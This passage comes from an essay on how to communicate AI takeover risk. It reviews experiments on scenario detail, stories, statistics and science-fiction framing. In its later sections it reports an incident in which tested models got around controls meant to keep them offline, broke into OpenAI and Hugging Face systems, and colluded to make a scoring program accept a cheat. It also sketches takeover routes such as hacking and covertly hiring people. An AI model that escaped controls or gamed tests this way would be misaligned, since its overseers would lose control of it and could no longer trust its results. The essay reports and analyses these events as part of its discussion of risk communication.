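where s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) is the strength of the evidence for the alternative. When a speaker names particular ways in which H could happen, listeners remember possibilities they had overlooked and give more weight to the ones they hear, so s(H) goes up.

Suppose a listener's evidence for "AI takes control" has a strength of 2 and her evidence for "people keep control" has a strength of 8 (the numbers are invented). She puts the chance of a takeover at 2/10, or 20%. If an advocate names several ways an AI could take control and this raises the 2 to 4, her estimate rises to 4/12, or 33%. A critic can use the same technique by listing the ways people could notice and stop the AI. If this raises the 8 to 12 and leaves the 2 unchanged, her estimate falls to 2/14, or 14%.

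Doctors are prone to this effect even in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old actress with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The others were given the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. In a second test, the researchers gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to occur, so the probabilities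 should have added up to 100%, but the four averages added up to 164%.

Later experiments found that naming an unlikely example can lower people's estimates, which complicates the advice this evidence suggests, that an advocate should name as many routes as possible. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely a cheerful eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals was to hate some types of pets. Some students read "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", others "hates horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, naming a typical case like tarantulas made almost no difference to the average estimate (57.3, against 56.2 with no case named), but naming an unlikely case like horses lowered it to 44.6. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues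 (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern.

The students seem to have averaged the likelihoods of the cases they read when they should have added them. If listeners judge claims about AI in the same way, "hacking, bribery or molecular machines" would sound less likely than "hacking or bribery" to anyone who finds the machines absurd, although the longer list can't be less probable. Some students in the 2001 experiment saw "horses" only in a list of words to memorise beforehand, and this had no effect on their answers. So it may matter whether a speaker includes the exotic technology in her claim or only mentions it elsewhere in the talk.

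Long lists have another drawback. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that spelling out the cases can often make an event seem less likely, because a detailed description is harder to take in and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. This happened especially when people would have thought of the details anyway.

Adding probabilities to the list can also backfire by making the outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea carried it, and rated the likelihood at 56 on average, on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 with no numbers marked. A second group read the names of seven kinds and rated it at 61. A third group saw the same seven names with a small probability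 beside each, such as 8%, and rated it at only 48, even though the seven probabilities added up to 58%. Another of their experiments described a drug that caused headaches in 70% of patients through one protein. People thought a headache less likely when the description added that the drug caused headaches in a further 0.001% through another protein.

If a speaker names six routes to takeover and honestly calls each one unlikely, her audience may come away with a lower estimate than if she had named the routes without giving figures. Stating the total as well doesn't solve the problem, since everyone in the flea experiment had read the total and the effect still appeared. All these experiments used familiar subjects such as illnesses and pets, so the effects on judgements about AI could be larger or smaller.

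### What "there are many ways" proves

Advocates often say that an AI would have many ways to win. Suppose there are six routes, each with a 10% chance of working, and that whether one works doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one works is about 47%. If people block one route completely, the chance that at least one of the other five works is still about 41%. This is a good answer to a lawmaker who wants to fund safer smart meters and do nothing else.

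Real routes are seldom independent, because they share premises. Every route in Karnofsky's essay needs AIs that try to overthrow people, and most need the copies to cooperate. Suppose the shared premise is 30% likely, and each of the six routes independently has a 10% chance of working if the premise is true and no chance if it is false. The chance that at least one route works is then 30% of 47%, or about 14%. With thirty routes it would be about 29%, and adding more could never raise it above 30%.

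If the 10% figure already includes the listener's doubt about the premise, each route must work one time in three when the premise is true, and the total comes to about 27%. A speaker who gives odds for each route should therefore say whether she is assuming that the AI wants control.

A long list of routes thus shows that blocking any one of them isn't enough. It doesn't show that an AI would try any of them, and it is a weak argument against a safeguard that would stop them all, such as a reliable way to switch the AI off. A sceptic who doubts the premise they all share has no reason to find six routes much more convincing than one, so the speaker would do better to argue for that premise.

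### Inferring a bad case from a bad example

Many listeners judge the whole case by the one example they hear. This can be reasonable, since a speaker will presumably start with her best example. If that one is poor, the others are probably worse.

A small model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how strong the inference can be. A sceptic puts the chance that advanced AI could take control at 30%. She thinks that if the claim is true, advocates will have a plausible best example 80% of the time. If it is false, clever people will still manage to think of one 30% of the time. Among 1,000 claims like this one, 300 would be true and 700 false:

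| The speaker's best example is | Claim true | Claim false | Share of such claims that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plausible | 240 | 210 | 240 of 450, about 53% |
| implausible | 60 | 490 | 60 of 550, about 11% |

A plausible example raises a listener's belief from 30% to about 53%, and an implausible one lowers it to about 11%. The drop to 11% follows from what she already believed and the assumption that she has heard the best example available, so she needn't be hostile or careless to reach it.

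That assumption is fair when the speaker knows the subject, had time to prepare and chose the example to convince this audience. If a campaigner gets half an hour with a senator and spends it on molecular machines, the senator can reasonably suppose that the campaigner had nothing better. The assumption is unfair when the speaker chose the example for another reason, as Yudkowsky did when he chose nanotechnology because of Drexler's calculations, not because it sounds believable. It is also unfair when someone else chose the example. A person who first reads about "diamondoid bacteria" in an attack by Torres has seen an example picked by a critic, and critics don't look for the best one. A sceptic who has read Karnofsky's essay also shouldn't keep treating nanotechnology as the best that advocates can offer.

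The sceptic also has to be able to tell a plausible example from an implausible one, and trained chemists could not agree on whether the nanotechnology was plausible. An advocate might argue that the methods of a much more capable opponent would sound implausible to us anyway. But that argument weakens the evidence from plausible examples as well as implausible ones. If true claims in the model have a plausible example, say, 40% of the time instead of 80%, an implausible example lowers the sceptic's belief only from 30% to about 27%, and a plausible one raises it only to about 36%.

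### Burdensome details, and useful ones

Yudkowsky knew about the conjunction fallacy long before he published the nanotechnology story. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) advised readers to be wary of the word "and", to feel every extra detail as a burden, and to ask of each one, "How do we know this detail?" In one of his examples, a forecaster predicts that China will refuse to abide by an agreement to control nanotechnology and that an arms race will follow. Yudkowsky asks how the forecaster can know it will be China.

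In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky also recalls talking to an admirer of a futurist who claimed that universes replicate through black holes manufactured by advanced civilisations. He told the admirer that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for that particular one. The futurist had offered support for the claim that universes replicate, and the admirer had taken it as support for the details about black holes and civilisations too.

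By this standard, each detail in the *AGI Ruin* story makes it less likely. Yudkowsky meant the story as a lower bound, which has to be possible but needn't be likely. Still, a listener who takes it for a forecast and discounts it for every detail is doing what he told his readers to do. His advice to judge each claim separately also limits what that listener can reject, since a good reason to doubt the bacteria is not a reason to doubt that an AI could win by hacking and bribery.

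Detail should raise belief when it shows the listener a route that she had thought impossible. Someone might be 95% sure that software has no way to overpower people, and think that if there were a way, an AI would use it 20% of the time. She would then put the danger at 1% (5% of 20%, again with invented numbers). If a speaker convinces her that a way exists, by explaining how an AI could earn money, rent servers and hire people who never learn who employs them, her estimate should rise to 20%. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because she now rates both a takeover by this route and a takeover by any route as more likely than before, and the first is still no likelier than the second.

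Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but objected to using them as the main tool for estimating its probability. Describing another way an AI could overpower people will not persuade someone who already believes it could but doubts that it would ever try.

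## How vivid and personal stories affect concern

People can decide that a danger is more likely than they had thought and still not worry about it, so researchers who test messages also measure worry, psychological closeness and support for policies. In experiments, stories have raised worry a little and closeness rather more. Their effect on policy support has ranged from none to substantial, although many advocates expect a good story to raise all three.

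### How a story is supposed to work

According to the usual theory, a story about particular people in a particular place calls up images and absorbs the reader, a state researchers call *transportation*. An absorbed reader pays more attention to the events than to her surroundings, and she argues back less. People who notice an attempt to change their minds tend to resist by thinking of counterarguments, but a reader who wants to know whether a patient survives may not notice the attempt, or may not want to spoil the story by arguing with it. Sympathy for a character can have the same effect, because people argue less with someone they trust. A risk that appears in somebody's kitchen may also feel closer than one described in general terms, and people may be more willing to act on it.

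In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) pooled earlier experiments to test whether stories persuade by absorbing people. Stories absorbed people more than plain arguments did, but absorption accounted for only about 0.01 standard deviations of the stories' extra persuasive effect, and 0.13 came from something else. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. With a difference of 0.13, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 55% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.) Only seven of the experiments had measured absorption or something like it, so the estimate is uncertain. Still, it gives little support to the idea that stories persuade mainly by absorbing people.

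More than thirty years of psychology experiments on vividness have also produced mixed results. In some, vivid messages persuaded better than dull ones, in others they persuaded worse, and in others vividness made no difference.

### What stories do better than statistics

How persuasive a story is depends on what it is compared with. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.24 standard deviations overall, and by 0.32 on beliefs, compared with people who saw nothing or something unrelated. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) had earlier found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, an effect of about the same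 size.

A leaflet would probably also work better than telling people nothing. In 14 of the comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues collected, the other group got the same information without a story. They found no significant difference on any outcome in these comparisons, but the estimates were so imprecise that stories could still have a large advantage. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. That would help an advocate who needs to reach millions of people, but not one who already has a senator's attention for half an hour.

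Several other reviews compare stories with plain messages or with statistics:

- Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 experiments, nearly all on health, and found stories ahead by 0.14 standard deviations. The advantage was still there (0.16) at follow-ups that took place two months later on average.
- *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014) covers health campaigns.
- Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, reviewed messages about the environment.

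| Review | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oschatz and Marker | no clear difference | stories ahead | stories ahead |
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | statistics ahead | statistics ahead | stories ahead |
| Choi and colleagues | stories raise the sense of risk | statistics help under some conditions | stories raise intentions |

The reviews agree that stories are effective at influencing intentions, meaning what people say they will do. They disagree about attitudes, and neither of the health reviews finds that stories have an advantage in influencing beliefs. This makes sense, because one case can show that a harm is possible and what it is like, but not how common it is. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, call people's readiness to trust a single case over figures the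 "anecdotal bias". An earlier draft, Freling et al. (2014), points out that someone can find an isolated anecdote to support any position.

In their review of 61 papers, Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when the audience was emotionally engaged, as when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics did better when people were less engaged. An AI that could kill everyone is a severe threat, which seems to favour stories, but a listener who thinks the idea is science fiction may not feel threatened. If so, stories would work best on people who are already uneasy and worst on the sceptics whom advocates most want to reach, though nobody has tested this for AI.

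The choice between stories and statistics is also odd for a warning about loss of control, because no AI has ever taken over, so there are no statistics on takeovers. A speaker can give figures on hacking, fraud or lost jobs, but for a takeover she has mostly surveys of experts and calculations that produce large numbers, like Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and neither is a record of harm.

Advice to use video has some support. Choi and colleagues found that video strengthened the effect of stories on people's sense of risk. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a review of 25 studies, reports significant effects for audio and video but not for print. However, Oschatz and Marker found that print did at least as well immediately afterwards, with an effect of 0.23 against 0.08 for audio and video, though this difference could be due to chance.

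The setting may matter more than the medium. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories, where participants have little choice but to pay attention, and 0.11 in field experiments, though the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. They found only four experiments on how important people considered an issue, too few to say whether stories change that judgement. This is a serious gap for AI because many voters already believe it is dangerous but rank the danger far below the cost of living.

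### One victim or many

People often care more about one particular person than about thousands described by a number, and offer that person more help. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. Tabi Ward led an experiment for her honours thesis to test whether the effect occurs in warnings about AI, and her team summarised the results in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

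In June 2023, the researchers used ChatGPT to draft short texts about four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each text had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers edited the texts to keep length and tone the same. They recruited 1,794 members of the public in the United States, Britain and Australia, who each read one text and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

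Concern rose after every text, and it rose more after the texts about one victim. The overall rise is hard to interpret because every participant read a text, and people may report more concern because they guess what the researchers expect. Comparing the victim stories with the statistics avoids this problem, and the difference between them was 0.06 on the team's measure of concern (p = 0.016). The effect is probably real but small. In a sample of this size, that p-value implies a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, which would put the average reader of a victim's story above roughly 54% of those who read the statistics.

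The team also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference was due to vividness. This method splits an effect into a part that runs through a measured variable and a part that does not. About 0.04 of the 0.06 ran through how vivid readers found the text, and almost nothing (0.002) through how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining 0.02 was too small to tell apart from zero, so the team described the effect as fully mediated by vividness. That is a strong description when a third of the estimate is left over. The researchers also didn't assign vividness at random, and readers may call a text vivid because it worried them.

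The most compelling text was the story of one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only story about something that hadn't happened, since the others came from news reports. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates who have to describe future events, because readers evidently don't need a real case to worry.

Ward's study does not show that exotic examples work, because it compared a victim's story with statistics on the same risk and never compared a strange threat with a familiar one. Unlike the facial-recognition story, the nerve-agent story was invented, and its harm was deadlier. Nerve agents are a familiar weapon that has killed people before, and a reader can fear them without believing that an AI would ever seek control. To test exotic examples, researchers would have to tell the same victim's story twice, once with a nerve agent and once with self-copying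 molecular machines.

The team's practical advice went further than its data. The team recommended the argument that AIs could earn money, rent more hardware and grow into a "population" of billions, which it considered easier to imagine than a puzzle from the AI safety literature in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level. That may be right, but the experiment included neither example, and the population argument looks more like the statistical texts because it has no victim and includes a very large number.

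The identifiable-victim effect is also less well established than its fame suggests. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment in which people were more willing to help a single identified victim, but did not find the effect (*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*). They measured help and Ward's team measured concern, so both results can be right, but campaigners cannot count on one sympathetic character to bring in donations.

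### Feeling close and wanting something done

The reader can also be the main character in a story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described a system that helps people write about their own lives as if some event had happened. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. AI programs then write an opening in which the event reaches her, predict how it would affect her and plan a plot. She continues the story herself for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more AI text did not feel closer to the issue afterwards.

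The two experiments were about science funding (1,007 people) and satellite cybersecurity (894 people), not the dangers of AI. For science funding, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the US government had cut training grants. For cybersecurity, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. For comparison, some people read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The expert-written story on science was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment.

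These are the gains from co-writing, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

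Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments. But when the comparison was with the expert-written story, attitudes on satellites shifted more than three times as much as attitudes on science.

Subtracting one comparison in the table from the other suggests that the expert-written stories raised closeness by about 0.44 and 0.52 over unrelated writing. They changed policy attitudes by about −0.06 and +0.13, and neither policy figure is clearly different from zero. Most campaigners can offer only fixed stories like these, and the results suggest that such a story can make an issue feel much closer to people without changing what they support.

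Ashkinaze and colleagues think co-writing had a larger effect on views about satellites than on views about science funding because fewer people had made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their views on it more strongly. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject moved by 0.32 on policy compared with readers of the expert-written story, while those who knew more hardly moved. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were and asked different questions in the two experiments. The science questions were about personal benefit and the share of federal spending that medical research should get, while some of the seven satellite questions were about opposing politicians who would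 cut the budget.

It is unclear which of the two subjects AI resembles more. Most people have heard a lot about AI, and American liberals and conservatives have moved apart on whether it could end humanity. Probably fewer people have thought about how an AI could keep running after someone tried to switch it off. If the explanation is right, a story about that would change more minds than another story about AI in general.

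When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared co-writing with the expert-written stories across both experiments, absorption alone accounted for almost none of the difference in attitudes. Closeness accounted for most of the difference they could explain. They measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so they cannot be sure which came first.

A test on climate change gave a more discouraging result. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, assigned American parents to read one of three texts about 2050: a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger living then, or a letter written as if by their own child, whose name, age and location they had supplied. Each text described one future in which society acted on climate change and one in which it did too little.

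Both letters made the 1,654 parents in the final sample feel more empathy for people living in 2050 than the report did, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Support for a package of climate policies did not change detectably. The estimated changes were −0.01 and −0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the data are compatible with a gain of at most about 0.2 points. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters raised the share who gave it by an estimated three or four percentage points, but this could easily be chance. A letter from one's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

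The groups in the trial may not be comparable. Powdthavee and colleagues had planned to analyse only people who opened both futures, which left 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The parents who stayed with the letters may have been more patient or more interested in the subject. That would probably make the letters look more effective than they were, so the lack of any effect on policy is more striking.

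The trial also does not refute the claim that vividness or closeness moves people to act. The warm, personal letters did not make the future seem more vivid than the report did, and they did not clearly reduce parents' uncertainty about the effects of climate change or their sense that it would mostly affect strangers. Empathy on its own did not increase support for policy.

### Details that people refuse to believe

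Specific details help readers picture a story, but they also give sceptics a claim to reject. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that "More specificity is not always more credible." In their science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both when they asked participants what had worked and when they asked what had not. Some people accepted that the wait could be that long but denied that cuts to science funding would cause it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

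Their own results suggest that a story can change attitudes even when some readers doubt it. Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes moved most. Only a minority complained, and people can find a story overdone and still take something from it. Advocates therefore needn't remove every detail that someone might question. But these stories described long waits and failed card payments. Molecular machines are much harder to accept, and readers who dismiss them as science fiction may not go on to imagine the consequences.

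A reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that its findings carry over to AI takeover, because takeover stories need to be very specific and too much specificity seems to backfire. The reader also thought that people easily generalise too far from studies like Ward's. The reader cited no experiment but did identify a real difference. A story about a deepfake victim doesn't need to explain how deepfakes work, while a story about a takeover has to explain how the AI got control.

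Stories can also make a good outcome seem less likely. In the climate trial, people who read a letter rated the better future as less likely than people who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Their estimates for the worse future hardly differed. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, it matters for people who warn about AI, who usually want to say both that the danger is grave and that a treaty or law could prevent it. Readers who think prevention is unlikely have less reason to support such measures.

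### Whether concern is the right target

Ward's team measured success by how much people's concern rose. A commenter on their summary objected that concern might be a good proxy if people also come to understand something true about the world, but is a poor target otherwise. The commenter favoured vivid language as long as it was technically valid and gave people correct intuitions. He or she also pointed out that the strawberry puzzle was meant to illustrate a technical problem to people already deep in the subject, not to alarm anyone. In reply, the team accepted the point about the strawberry and agreed that their outcome measure was imprecise.

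A lawmaker worried by the nerve-agent story might tighten the rules on chemical suppliers without learning why people might be unable to switch an AI off. Another reader might conclude that AI systems hate people. Both would count as successes if a study measured only concern, and so would a reader who understood the argument.

The techniques also work for false claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use a system like theirs to make an invented risk feel personal, and that asking people to write their own stories reduces but does not remove the danger of manipulation. Ward's team similarly suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in making people fear nuclear power, and they take no position on whether raising concern about AI is good. Advocates who are sure of the danger may not mind this, but sceptics have reason to be wary of a message designed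 only to worry them, and may trust the speaker less if they notice.

Comments from the satellite experiment show that a personal story can teach people something. About a third of the positive ones described discovering how much daily life depends on satellites, or how exposed it is to their failure. By imagining an ordinary evening, many of these people realised that they relied on card and phone payments and carried no cash, which is a real, existing weakness and useful to know about. A vulnerability argument needs details like this, which are believable but new to the audience.

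Other participants learned less. In the science experiment, 13% of the negative comments came from people who had focused on their own situation and lost sight of science funding as a policy. About 17% of those in the satellite experiment said that the story never explained how an attack had caused the disruption, or how better security could have prevented it. A story about AI could easily fail in the same way. One about a family whose hospital loses its computers may be vivid and personal, but readers still need to learn how an AI got into the system, what it gained by doing so and why nobody could remove it. Researchers could check whether readers have understood this by asking them to explain in their own words what might go wrong, as well as asking how worried they are.

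## Why audiences dismiss warnings as science fiction

When researchers asked people why they rejected a warning about AI, hardly anyone mentioned science fiction. Advocates, however, worry a good deal about sounding like it. In 2013 leplen made this complaint about molecular machines, and it is still a common reason for preferring plainer examples.

### The reasons people give

The most direct evidence is in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which analyses a 2023 survey. The research group asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) one-sentence statement about extinction, and why. One researcher sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a colleague checked the sorting. A comment could count under more than one theme.

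| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What people typically wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities | 36% | nuclear war, pandemics or climate change matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too weak at present to worry about |
| Control | 8.8% | people program AI, so it does what they tell it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do good, and people should embrace it |
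| Not capable | 5.0% | AI isn't intelligent or conscious enough to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | worried people have watched too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The most common objection comes partly from the statement's wording, because many people were responding to its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). Someone can reject the comparison and still want the government to act on AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that naming other great threats may provoke a backlash, though its data can't show whether this happened. Some people who work on AI had the same objection. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, grants that the chance of an AI going rogue may have risen, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent.

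About ten people, roughly 1% of those surveyed, mentioned science fiction. This probably understates how many had films in mind, because the researchers coded only what people wrote explicitly. For example, they filed one respondent's dismissal of "catastrophic fairy tales" under "control". The researchers also warn that people may not know why they disagree, and that the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Someone who first thinks of killer robots may write that climate change is more pressing, because that answer sounds more considered. People with several reasons may also write down only one, so answering it may not persuade them.

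The survey is also old. One respondent thought AI was nowhere near dangerous because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. Fewer people would say that today, so the "not yet" group has probably shrunk.

Even so, the table suggests that advocates may be spending their time on the wrong objection. Much of the dispute over nanotechnology is about how software could overpower people in the physical world, yet only two people in 342 objected that AI has no body. About thirty said AI would stay under human control, usually because it can do only what its programmers tell it, and one of them asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Some of the 80 or so who denied that AI would cause extinction may have been thinking of the physical problem without saying so. But a speaker with five minutes should probably use them to explain why an AI might not do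 as it is told.

### When a warning sounds like a film

Listeners who hear that machines may turn on people already know the story from fiction. One person in the survey pointed out that a subject can be popular in fiction without being likely in reality. But popularity in fiction isn't a reason to think the danger is unreal, since novelists wrote about people travelling to the Moon long before anyone went.

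Other respondents suspected that people worry about AI because of films. If people who had seen *The Terminator* would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is poor evidence of danger. This is a good reason not to treat public polls as evidence about the risk, but a much weaker reason to dismiss an argument whose steps listeners can check for themselves.

The resemblance to science fiction can also help, because films give listeners a picture that the speaker would otherwise have to create. The Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug thinks advocates should stop denying the resemblance. In skluug's view, the case for worry needs only two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Those claims also make a good plot, which is why so many films use them.

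Several well-known advocates have objected to associating AI risk with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that come to hate humanity had damaged work on the problem. Yudkowsky complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

As skluug points out, Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator*, decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. In the sequel, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. This reflects an idea researchers call *instrumental convergence*, that an AI with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew for much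 the same reason.

The film is most useful to an advocate for explaining why an AI would want control, which the scene with the plug does in a few seconds. Molecular machines and hacked computers don't explain this. The scene also addresses the respondent's question about why people couldn't shut the computer off.

The film is a much worse guide to how a takeover would go. Skluug sets aside the time travel and concedes that the war is a fairly even fight in which the machines never do anything very clever. Skluug replies that advocates who object to the film on these grounds should say the real danger is "worse than Terminator". But a listener who relies on the film will expect armed robots and a resistance that stands a chance, and she may feel safe as long as she sees no robots. The film also seems to support the idea that an AI needs a body to hurt anyone.

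Skluug suspects that advocates reject the comparison to *The Terminator* mostly from embarrassment. They know that people find the plot silly and don't want to seem silly themselves, so they say that the danger is something else. Skluug considers this both dishonest and bad tactics. If a speaker says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone, her audience will wonder whether she is hiding something.

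Trying to distance AI risk from *The Terminator* can also lead to mistakes. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article saying that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film, using two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AIs seek "influence", which Matthews took to mean influence over people. Christiano replied that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or the theme to the misreading.

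skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids as evidence that films can help a cause. Astronomers saw a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and work to prepare for asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this with other risks. In his account, the collision also played a large part, and it was real and in the news before the films came out. For decades, people who warned about AI had films about the danger but no comparable real event to point to.

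### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that AI agents can now get past technical safeguards, cooperate over channels that nobody has approved and do dangerous things without a human telling them to.

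*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into an incident involving about 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed-off computing environment. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent several days working together to try to make the scoring program accept the cheat. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

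Before this incident, a speaker who used the vulnerability argument had to rely mostly on what human criminals had done with insecure computers. She can now point to AI agents that found and exploited the weaknesses without instructions to attack that company. She can also use the incident to directly answer people who say that AI does only what it is programmed to do. It is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate with each other, because agents with separate tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work. However, copies of a single model did most of this, and the agents sometimes got in each other's way.

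The agents in this incident were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards. This isn't evidence that an AI wanted power over people. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent (Fortune, 2026), and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Advocates can fairly reply that they never claimed malice was necessary. They fear an AI that takes whatever access its goal seems to require, and an AI that breaks into another company's computers to get a better test score is a small example. But OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once its staff saw what was happening, and the agents did not prevent it. A speaker who describes this as an attempted takeover is exaggerating, and listeners who look it up will find that out.

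### The Engagious tests

That summer, the opinion research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and used dial tests, in which listeners turn a dial to show how they react to each passage. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of testing.

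In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious tried to make catastrophe believable by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. It argued that if the people who make the technology are worried, participants should be too. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. But participants supported all six policies that the firm described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

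For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm removed the three executives and added a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. The new script began with problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then presented the incident as an emerging problem, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with the policies. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

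The new script also included an open acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming films and programmes, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the acknowledgement may have given them a familiar reference point. Similarly, skluug recommends admitting with good humour that the claim sounds crazy and then standing by it. In these groups, at least, people could think of such films and still take the warning seriously.

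It is hard to say what caused the improvement. Engagious changed several things between the rounds:

- it took out the company leaders;
- it put in the Hugging Face incident;
- it acknowledged the resemblance to science fiction;
- it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

Any of these could have helped. Conservatives had disliked the appeal to the executives, so removing it might have improved the script even if nothing had replaced it. Engagious also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and the second groups met two or three weeks later, when AI may have been more in the news. People in a focus group hear each other, so one horrified person can influence how the rest respond. The firm's summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, so it's unclear what "sizable" means.

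A proper test would randomly assign people to one of four otherwise identical scripts, with or without the incident and with or without the acknowledgement. It would also need repeating, because surprise may have caused part of the effect. Someone who has already read about Hugging Face and was unmoved is unlikely to be horrified on hearing about it again.

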